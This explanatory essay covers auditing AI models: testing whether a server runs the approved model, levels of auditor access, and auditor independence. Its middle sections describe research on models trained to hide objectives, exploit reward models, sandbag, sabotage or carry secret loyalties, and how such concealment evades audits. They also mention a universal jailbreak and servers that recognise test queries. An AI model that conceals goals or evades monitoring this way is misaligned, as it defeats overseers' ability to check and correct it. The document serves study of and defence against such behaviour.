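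Some companies already run AI services on similar principles. *Attestable Audits* cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, as a system whose software outsiders can rebuild and inspect. The signed hash is useful only if someone does so, because it identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is safe.

### Identity tests through the interface

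If the server provides neither proofs nor attestations, the inspector can still ask it questions and compare its answers with the approved model's.

In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) designed such a test for image classifiers, to catch a dishonest cloud provider. A trusted third party alters ordinary images slightly until the model is close to choosing a different label. Any change to the model is then likely to change some of those labels. The user sends about seven of the images, and if even one label differs from the recorded one, the provider isn't running the licensed model. The test detected every altered or compressed model they tried. The images look normal and each user's set is used only once, so the provider can't easily recognise a test and answer it with the licensed model.

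A language model can give a different answer each time, so a single mismatch proves nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. The inspector collects answers to the same prompts from her own copy and from the server. She scores each pair of answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then calculates

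D = (average score within her copy's answers) + (average score within the server's answers) − 2 × (average score between the two)

If the same model wrote both sets, D should be close to zero.

In a small example with one prompt, the inspector asks four times how a patient should take a tablet, and treats each word as a token:

| Inspector's copy | Hospital's server |
|---|---|
| twice daily with food | every morning with food |
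| twice daily with water | every morning after food |
| twice daily after food | every evening with food |
| once daily with food | every morning with water |

The six pairs within the left column have 15 matching words in total, an average of 2.5. The right column also averages 2.5. The 16 pairs that take one answer from each column have 20 matches, an average of 1.25. So

D = 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.25 = 2.5

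To find out whether 2.5 is surprisingly large, she mixes the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways. The real division gives 2.5, and none of the others gives more than 0.75. If one model had written all eight answers, the real division would have given the largest value only one time in 35, or about 3%. She concludes that the server is probably running something else. Four answers per group are enough here only because the two sets differ so much.

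Gao and colleagues ran their tests with 25 prompts, about ten answers to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that sample size, the test detected compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It nearly always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it detected switches between some closely related Llama models only about three times in four.

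They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Chance alone would have produced one or two such results. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's would have.

A difference between the tested model and the one in use doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model or made a mistake in its settings. Evidence of deliberate substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 such services and found frequent mismatches among those claiming to offer GPT or DeepSeek models. Two services sold as GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

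Later work found these tests less reliable than the first results suggested. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the same test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance. Answers from a reputable provider could also differ considerably from other answers by the same model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such legitimate differences. Providers choose how randomly a model picks its words, add their own instructions, and penalise repetition, usually without documenting these choices. When the company adjusted the test by Gao and colleagues to accept all these settings, the test never detected a provider that used a different model for one request in ten, even with 200 requests.

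Its own method examines each answer separately. It runs the claimed model on the answer's text and calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how improbable token t is under the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that sₜ would have if the claimed model had generated the token. An honest provider's settings tend to shift z for all answers together, so the method first adjusts for the average shift. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. A substitute model produces a few such answers, while the rest look normal.

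With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It is weakest when the substitute is an older release of the same model at the same size, and in one setting it never detected such a substitute at 10%.

The hospital's inspector has an easier task than an anonymous customer because she can make the exact settings part of her approval and generate her reference answers with those settings and the same compressed file. This leaves fewer innocent differences to allow for, so a simple test should regain some of its power. If the model were secret, she would have no copy to run and could only compare current answers with those she collected on the day of the audit.

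A dishonest server can defeat any of these tests if it recognises the questions. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue Wikipedia snippets in five languages, and these prompts would stand out among discharge notes. The inspector should use realistic notes and send them through doctors' ordinary accounts at irregular times.

### Why a proof about fixed cases is not enough

Even when the server is known to be running the tested model, the test results may not reflect how that model treats patients. Luck and colleagues' forged-data attack succeeded even though the proofs were valid and the model never changed. They trace the problem to a gap in the definition of what such proofs guarantee.

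Existing schemes prove a statement about one particular set of cases S:

f(h, S) = 1 if model h gets at most a fraction t of the cases in S wrong

The inspector wants to know something else:

F(h) = 1 if h gets at most a fraction t wrong among all the cases that S was meant to represent

In cryptography, a proof system is sound if nobody can prove a false statement. The statement proved here refers to S, so soundness guarantees only f. A developer that knows S can build a model for which f is true but F is false. Even the three schemes in their survey that resisted forged data guarantee only f.

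Their fix changes the order of events so that the developer can't fit its model to the cases. The developer first commits to its model, the inspector then draws n new cases at random, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on them.

A random sample can still be unlucky, so the inspector needs a margin δ. She accepts the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. Luck and colleagues prove that a model with a true error rate of at most t then passes, and one with a true rate above t + 2δ fails, except with a probability of at most

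2e^(−2nδ²)

in either case. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is below one in a thousand. If the inspector wants an error rate of 5%, she accepts up to 7% on the sample and can be almost sure that the true rate is no higher than 9%.

An inspector with only 200 cases needs a margin of 9.6 points to keep the probability of a mistake at 5%. She would have to accept a model that got 14.6% of the sample wrong, and could conclude only that its true error rate is below about 24%. The formula is cautious, and one designed for low error rates would give a smaller margin, but 200 cases are still too few for a strict standard.

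Proofs take a long time for large samples. At the speed South and colleagues measured for nanoGPT, proving a single token for each of 10,000 cases would take 322 days on one machine. An enclave could run the same test in little more time than it takes to run the model.

The inspector also needs new cases for every audit, because the developer sees the cases used in each proof. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on a public test set or reuses one that the developer has largely seen. Ten thousand discharge notes with agreed correct answers would take doctors months to prepare. This is a strong argument for enclaves, which keep the cases hidden from the developer. Even with an enclave, a developer that could submit hundreds of versions and see each score might adapt to the hidden test, so the inspector should limit the number of attempts.

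The repair doesn't work for every kind of claim. To show that its training protected patients' privacy, a developer has to prove something about the training data, which it chose itself, so the inspector can't replace the data with a fresh sample. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also aims to certify how a model will perform on new cases, but relative to training data the developer has committed to, so somebody else has to vouch for the data.

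The repaired guarantee covers only patients like those in the sample. If the inspector draws her cases from adult wards and the hospital later uses the model for children, her test doesn't measure its error rate on them. The test would also fail to detect a backdoor with a secret trigger.

### Where the trust goes

All these methods move the inspector's trust from the developer or the host to somebody else. With the zero-knowledge proofs that South and colleagues used, the inspector must partly trust the people who generated the system's public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who had all of those numbers could forge proofs. More than 75 parties had contributed by the time Waiwitlikhit and colleagues wrote, and the system is secure if at least one of them destroyed their share. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need this setup.

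An enclave shifts trust from the developer to the chip's maker, and an identity test shifts it to the inspector, who has to keep her questions secret. This is usually an improvement, because a developer gains directly from a good score, while a chip maker has little reason to care whether one hospital's model passes. Every method still requires trust in whoever wrote the test.

### Updates

The guarantee ends when the model is updated, because the new model has a different hash. If the server runs only the model with the approved hash, the hospital can't install a correction for a dangerous error until the inspector has tested it. If the server allows other models, the approval may soon apply to one that is no longer in use.

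After a developer changes the model, the inspector should repeat the whole test with new cases, rather than test only what the developer says it changed. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model a little further on computer code, and its continuations of Wikipedia text also changed. Their test detected this more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A correction to the model's advice on one drug might therefore also change its letters about others.

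Between updates, she could run an identity test every week. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest hospital would fail two or three times a year, so she should repeat a failed test with new questions before accusing anyone.

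## How much access an auditor needs

The hospital's inspector can open the model's files without asking the developer, but auditors of secret models see only what the developer chooses to show them. This is often only the answers to their questions, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and developers rarely let outsiders examine a model's internals, source code or training data.

### Levels of access

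*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines four levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

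Other writers use these terms differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having a running system's logs, prompts and settings but not the model's weights, which is what a company deploying someone else's model usually has. Auditors should therefore list in their reports what they were able to do, because readers learn very little from a phrase like "grey-box audit".

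Each kind of access helps with different claims and puts different secrets at risk:

| Access | Claims it helps to test | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model behaves as stated, on the inputs tried; the approved model is still running, if the auditor has reference answers | Little, though a competitor could use the answers to imitate the model |
| Output probabilities | The same, usually with fewer queries | More material for imitation |
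| Weights and internal activity | The files are the producer's; the model behaves as stated | The weights, which a thief could run or sell |
| Fine-tuning | The model behaves as stated, including abilities it has learned to hide | A way to strip out safeguards |
| Training data, code, documents and staff | The producer made the model as stated | Trade secrets, and personal data in the training text |
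| Server logs and settings | The approved model is still running; it behaves as stated with real users | Patients' records |

The hospital's inspector still lacks the training data, which only the developer can provide, and the server logs, which she has to get from the hospital.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues begin with the problem that nobody can try every input. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter, and will probably miss a backdoor. She also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the system refuses a dangerous request, she doesn't know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it before it reached the model.

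If an auditor can only question the model, her results depend on the questions she thinks of, and a developer who knows those questions can fix the answers without fixing the underlying fault. She can't reliably find out why the model gave an answer, since its explanation often doesn't match how it produced that answer. She also can't tell the developer much about how to repair a fault.

Another argument for more access is that it allows better methods. With gradients, a program can search for inputs that make the model fail, rather than guess at them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, by using gradients to attack a public model and then trying the same text on them. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove. Searches of training data have uncovered serious problems, including sexual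 material involving children in widely used datasets.

Access to a model's activations might help an auditor show that a fault is absent. Suppose she worries that the model panders to its users' politics. If she can only query it, she can only collect examples in which it didn't pander. But if no program could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics.

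In "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. This is a weaker claim than the title. Whether black-box access is enough depends on what the audit is meant to establish.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, rejected all five complaints about black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She doesn't have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how the system treated real people. She argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, that engineers should find the faulty part, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't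 care what its reasoning looks like, and she considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense.

O'Neil is right about harms that show up in records. If the hospital's model recommends weaker painkillers to women, a year of discharge letters should reveal it, and the inspector doesn't need to know which weights are responsible. But a new model has no records yet, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no trace in them. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as access. O'Neil gets her data from the companies she audits, sometimes because a regulator insists on it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies such logs as outside-the-box access.

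*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such access gives evidence about the system itself and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. A provider can recognise the test questions or switch models after the test.

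The main objection to deeper access is that the weights could leak, which would expose the developer's trade secrets and might help criminals. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, and that employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to hire them. A weaker objection is that white-box work takes experts and time. Much of the time goes into settings that the developer has already worked out, sometimes over months, so an auditor who gets the developer's code can save most of that effort.

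### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test these arguments with an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a secret fault and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The fault concerned reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training so that it learns to write higher-scoring ones. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues made the model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 strange preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for film recommendations or for chocolate in recipes. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit these preferences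 and hide that it was doing so. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its aim. They left a few of the preferences out of the second stage to see whether the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models or only specific habits.

Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Marks and colleagues also tried two unusual ways of questioning it. The first has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the second has it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. A model may then reveal things it has learned not to say in its own replies. The first method produced information about the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At the higher rate, an auditor who took 20 samples would have a 91% chance of seeing this information at least once. Both methods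 count as black-box, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow either, so even an auditor who only wants to query the model should ask for a way to send raw text.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Their version also exploited the five preferences they had held back. After the concealment training, its answers almost never revealed the secret, even when an automated questioner had already been given it. The two unusual methods also failed to reveal it.

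They then examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One of the 20 strongest features became active whenever the model exploited a preference, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. No team had to find the fault from scratch, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led an auditor to it.

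### Automated auditors

A person who knows the answer can't play the game again, but a language model can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three language-model auditors from 2025. The first investigated the original hidden-objective model with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data, and found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability and the data search were key to its success. The researchers had also used this game to develop the auditor, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model may be lower.

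The second agent wrote tests for a behavior a researcher had specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The third held hundreds of probing conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, although a person had to read the suspicious conversations.

A larger comparison is less favourable to white-box methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for one country's interests. They combined two ways of teaching the behavior with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it, which gave 56 models. The stronger concealment training reduced the rate at which models confessed to between 1% and 2%, as the summary of *AuditBench* reports. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools:

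| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools are all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All these rates reflect lenient scoring, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

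One of the planted behaviors resembles the hospital's worry about a favored drug company. The model praised researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. The agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the weaker concealment training.

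Internal activity may still be useful to an auditor despite these results. Some white-box tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored or misread, and a more capable auditor might use it better. But in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change another model's behavior, and none of three tools for reading activations helped it predict better than reading the conversation alone. Most of the behaviors were simple, and the researchers still think such tools can be valuable in more sophisticated cases. They recommend treating causal conclusions drawn from these tools as only suggestive.

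Access to training data seems more useful. The *AuditBench* agent never had it, so the benchmark doesn't measure its value. In another round of the hidden-objective game, Anthropic tried a tool that translates activations into plain sentences. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as agents with other methods, but only when they couldn't see the training data. With the data, a keyword search found the fault in seconds. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) likewise reports that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it favoured, while checks of the training data identified the examples that taught it.

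Experiments so far support Casper and colleagues' demand for training data more strongly than their demand for access to model internals. However, the researchers in these games handed over the real data. A developer that had planted a backdoor would remove the incriminating documents first, so the inspector would also need evidence that the data she received had produced the weights.

More access also doesn't replace human attention. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Its summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of less serious oddities. A researcher who read the most suspicious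 conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The test was easy, since the saboteurs made no special effort to hide.

Models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, are harder to catch. To win in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

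### Access without handing over the model

Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces for auditors who need access to a model's internals but shouldn't be able to copy its weights. The auditor would send in a program, and the developer's computers would run it on the model and return only the results. She could write and test the program on a mock model first. The interface would let her read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model.

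The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. One step in a neural network typically multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W:

y = Wx

If x has d entries, an auditor who sees x and y for d sufficiently different inputs can arrange them as the columns of two tables, X and Y, and calculate

W = YX⁻¹

The activations from a few thousand words of text could be enough to recover, at least approximately, the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs. To prevent this, the interface would have to limit or summarise what it returns, which would make it less useful for exploration. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, and they regard designing a secure and flexible interface as an open problem.

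Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, with full access but no way to take anything out. Other industries already pay for on-site inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites. Financial auditing offers a legal model, in which auditors sign confidentiality agreements, follow common standards and face penalties for misusing what they learn. A secure room suits an investigation in which each finding suggests the next question. But the auditor works on the developer's machines, so she should check that the hashes of the files she is given match those of the released model.

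In a secure enclave, the auditor could replace the ordinary test of an attested audit with an interpretability program, without the developer ever learning what she was looking for. But every result that leaves the enclave can leak weights, as a remote interface can, so enclaves work best for tests that output a single score. They are less suitable when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

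### What the hospital's inspector should ask for

If the inspector trusts the developer, she has little reason to look inside the model. Most of what she needs is at the hospital: the hashes of the running files, the prompt template, the settings, the server logs, and past letters with the doctors' corrections. O'Neil's method fits this case well. The letters contain patients' data, so the inspector should read them at the hospital and take away only her counts. She should also ask the developer for its internal test results and a list of known weaknesses, which would help her choose cases. If she suspects an outsider poisoned the training text, she can ask the developer to search it.

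If she doesn't trust the developer, she should download the files herself and run them on a machine that neither the developer nor the hospital controls. She can do this, and run the following tests, without anyone's permission. The *AuditBench* results suggest that she should start with many varied prompts, including raw text and messages from invented users, and then look for further leads in the activations. Fine-tuning her own copy could reveal abilities that the model has learned to conceal.

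The auditor does need permission to see the training data, and this is the most important access to push for. She should ask to search all of it, in a secure room if necessary, and to repeat parts of the training run to check that the data is genuine, which is possible only if the developer kept checkpoints. If the developer refuses or can't comply, she should say so plainly in her report, because a clean result without the data is weak evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden behavior like those in *AuditBench*. If her audit would catch it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, where the tools succeeded 22% of the time on average, it falls only to 8%.

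A licensed model needs a different but simple arrangement. The weights are already on machines the hospital controls, so those machines could serve as the secure room if the developer consents. If the hospital instead buys answers over a network, the inspector has to request whatever access she needs. She should ask at least for raw-text queries, output probabilities and a version without the filters, and preferably for a remote interface to the internals. With only a chat window, she could still judge the quality of ordinary discharge letters, but she would have very little basis for telling the hospital that a developer it distrusts has hidden nothing in the model.

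## Who should be allowed to audit

A developer that opens its training data to an auditor has to trust the auditor to keep its secrets, and readers of the report have to trust that the auditor was thorough and honest. The hospital's inspector works for a health authority that may employ nobody who can examine a language model, so she may have to rely on someone else's audit and decide whose to trust.

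A good auditor is competent, gains nothing from a particular result, can keep secrets, and has to answer to somebody for a false report. None of the seven obvious candidates has all of these qualities.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Secrecy | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The producer | Highest | None | No secrets leave the company | Courts and regulators, if somebody discovers a false claim |
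| A competitor | High | Gains if its rival looks bad | Poor | Hardly anyone |
| A paid firm | Varies, but it can hire quickly | Depends on its client's fees | Set by contract | Its client, and sometimes a licensing body |
| A non-profit | High, with few people | Takes no fees, but needs the producer's permission | Set by contract | Its donors |
| A government institute | High in a few countries | Takes no fees, but has political masters | Good | Ministers and parliaments |
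| The operator | Knows the patients better than the model | Wants its purchase to work | Already guards patients' records | Patients and health regulators |
| Researchers without permission | Varies widely | High | They see no secrets | Hardly anyone |

### Insiders and rivals

The developer knows its model best and has to test it before anyone else can, but it also loses money if the result is bad. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) recommends outside assessments as a protection against blind spots, a milder concern than this conflict of interest. The developer's own tests are useful to an inspector only if she trusts the developer, so they are almost worthless when she suspects it of planting a backdoor.

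A rival developer has the skills to audit a model and no reason to be lenient. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and that August both published their results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

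These were real findings, and neither company had to hand over any weights. But each chose what to publish about the other while the other was doing the same, which gives both a reason to be gentle. The arrangement also depends on goodwill. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported in the same month that Anthropic had cut OpenAI off for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic promised to keep allowing safety tests. Rivals are a good source of test methods, but a hospital shouldn't let one company decide whether the hospital may use another's product.

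The hospital has the patients, the server logs and the doctors' corrections, so it can assess the letters better than any outsider. But it has also spent money on the system and told its board that the system works, so it would be better at supplying evidence than at reaching the verdict, especially on whether its own IT department has swapped the model.

### Outsiders with and without permission

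Commercial firms can grow fast when demand rises. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But the company under audit usually pays the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that an auditor may hold shares in the developer from an earlier job there, or hope to work for it later.

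Non-profits avoid taking fees from the developers they audit. METR, a Californian organisation that tests frontier models, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. It still needs a developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, and a developer that dislikes a report can invite another auditor next time. Losing access could harm an organisation that exists to study unreleased models as much as losing a fee would.

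Government institutes have security clearances and public money, but they often can't require companies to give them access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* states that the company's agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart are voluntary.

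Companies have the least influence over researchers who test a public service without asking permission, but can also shut them out most easily. In March 2024 more than 200 people signed a letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* explains that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited such research. A company could suspend a researcher's account, and the researcher had no formal way to appeal. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports a complaint from one signatory's organisation that embarrassing a company in public was the only way to have an effect.

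None of this applies to the hospital's model, because anyone can download and test it. But volunteers have no obligation to do so, and thousands of people may download the model without any of them checking how it handles drug doses.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to hire an accredited auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator in 473 plants.

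About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a step the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones.

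Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

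Some auditors worked under both systems during the trial and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false readings did not come from a lack of skill. Accreditation did not prevent them either, since all the auditors were accredited.

A simple model shows what the changes did. Suppose that an auditor expects future work worth V from a client, and that a bad report has a probability r of costing her that work. If she hides the problem instead, somebody catches her with probability q, and she then loses L. Honesty pays if

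qL > rV

Suppose an auditor's future work is worth $5 million, an unfavorable report would lose it half the time, and one false report in 20 is discovered. The penalty for a false report would then have to exceed $50 million to make honesty more profitable, and a small auditor doesn't have that much to lose. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally brings the chance of losing work over an unfavorable report close to zero, so even a modest penalty is enough. Back-checks increase the chance that a false report is discovered. Many auditors are honest without these measures, but readers of their reports can't tell which ones.

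### How far it carries over

A pollution reading is a number that a second engineer can measure again. An AI audit is often a search for something that may not be there, and two honest auditors can reach different answers. If two auditors each had the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench* and worked independently, they would disagree about half the time:

2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.49

Honest auditors can miss faults too, so a regulator that fined every miss would punish some of them. It could instead give auditors a few models with known faults, without telling them which, as researchers do in auditing games, and compare the auditors' results. This would measure skill and effort, but not whether an auditor would hide a finding about a real client.

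Back-checks also deter less when there are few audits. An auditor who falsifies 20 readings, each with a 10% chance of being measured again, has an 88% chance of facing at least one back-check, compared with 10% for an auditor who falsifies a single report on a single frontier model. When audits are this rare, a second qualified team would have to repeat all or most of them to deter falsification.

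Few teams can audit AI models. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". If a regulator excluded every firm that does other business with the developer and picked an auditor at random from the rest, it might have only two or three to choose from. The developer would soon know them all and could offer their employees jobs.

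Paying auditors from a central fund is the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy because it doesn't require many auditors. A levy on developers could finance the fund. But the Gujarat trial changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much central payment would achieve alone.

Hospitals resemble the Gujarat case more than frontier developers do. There are many hospitals, the test mostly involves counting bad letters, and many doctors and statisticians could do it after some training. A health authority could collect a flat fee from each hospital, choose its auditor at random, and have a second team re-mark one in five samples of letters.

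### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on all frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports that these embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behave as intended. They could watch training as it happens and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator on site before a training run began could also witness the commitment to the training data and supply the random number for the seed.

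Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon promised the same. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is one page long and voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It left companies to decide how to pay the evaluators, what to show them and who they should report to.

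On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, Anthropic appointed Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year together, about 29 times what METR received in contributions in 2024. METR has since raised commitments of around $71 million. The best argument for Accenture is its size, because it can assign far more people to the work than any non-profit and has income from other clients.

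On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum terms. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, "should not have other significant commercial business" with it, and should not tie any payment to its findings.

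Accenture seems to fail the test on other business. In December 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude so that they could install it for clients. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, its consultants would have to explain this to the clients who had just bought it.

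Accenture had signed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI deal makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a commercial interest in both leading developers. Accenture may also see both companies' secrets, since ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that it will do similar work for other developers.

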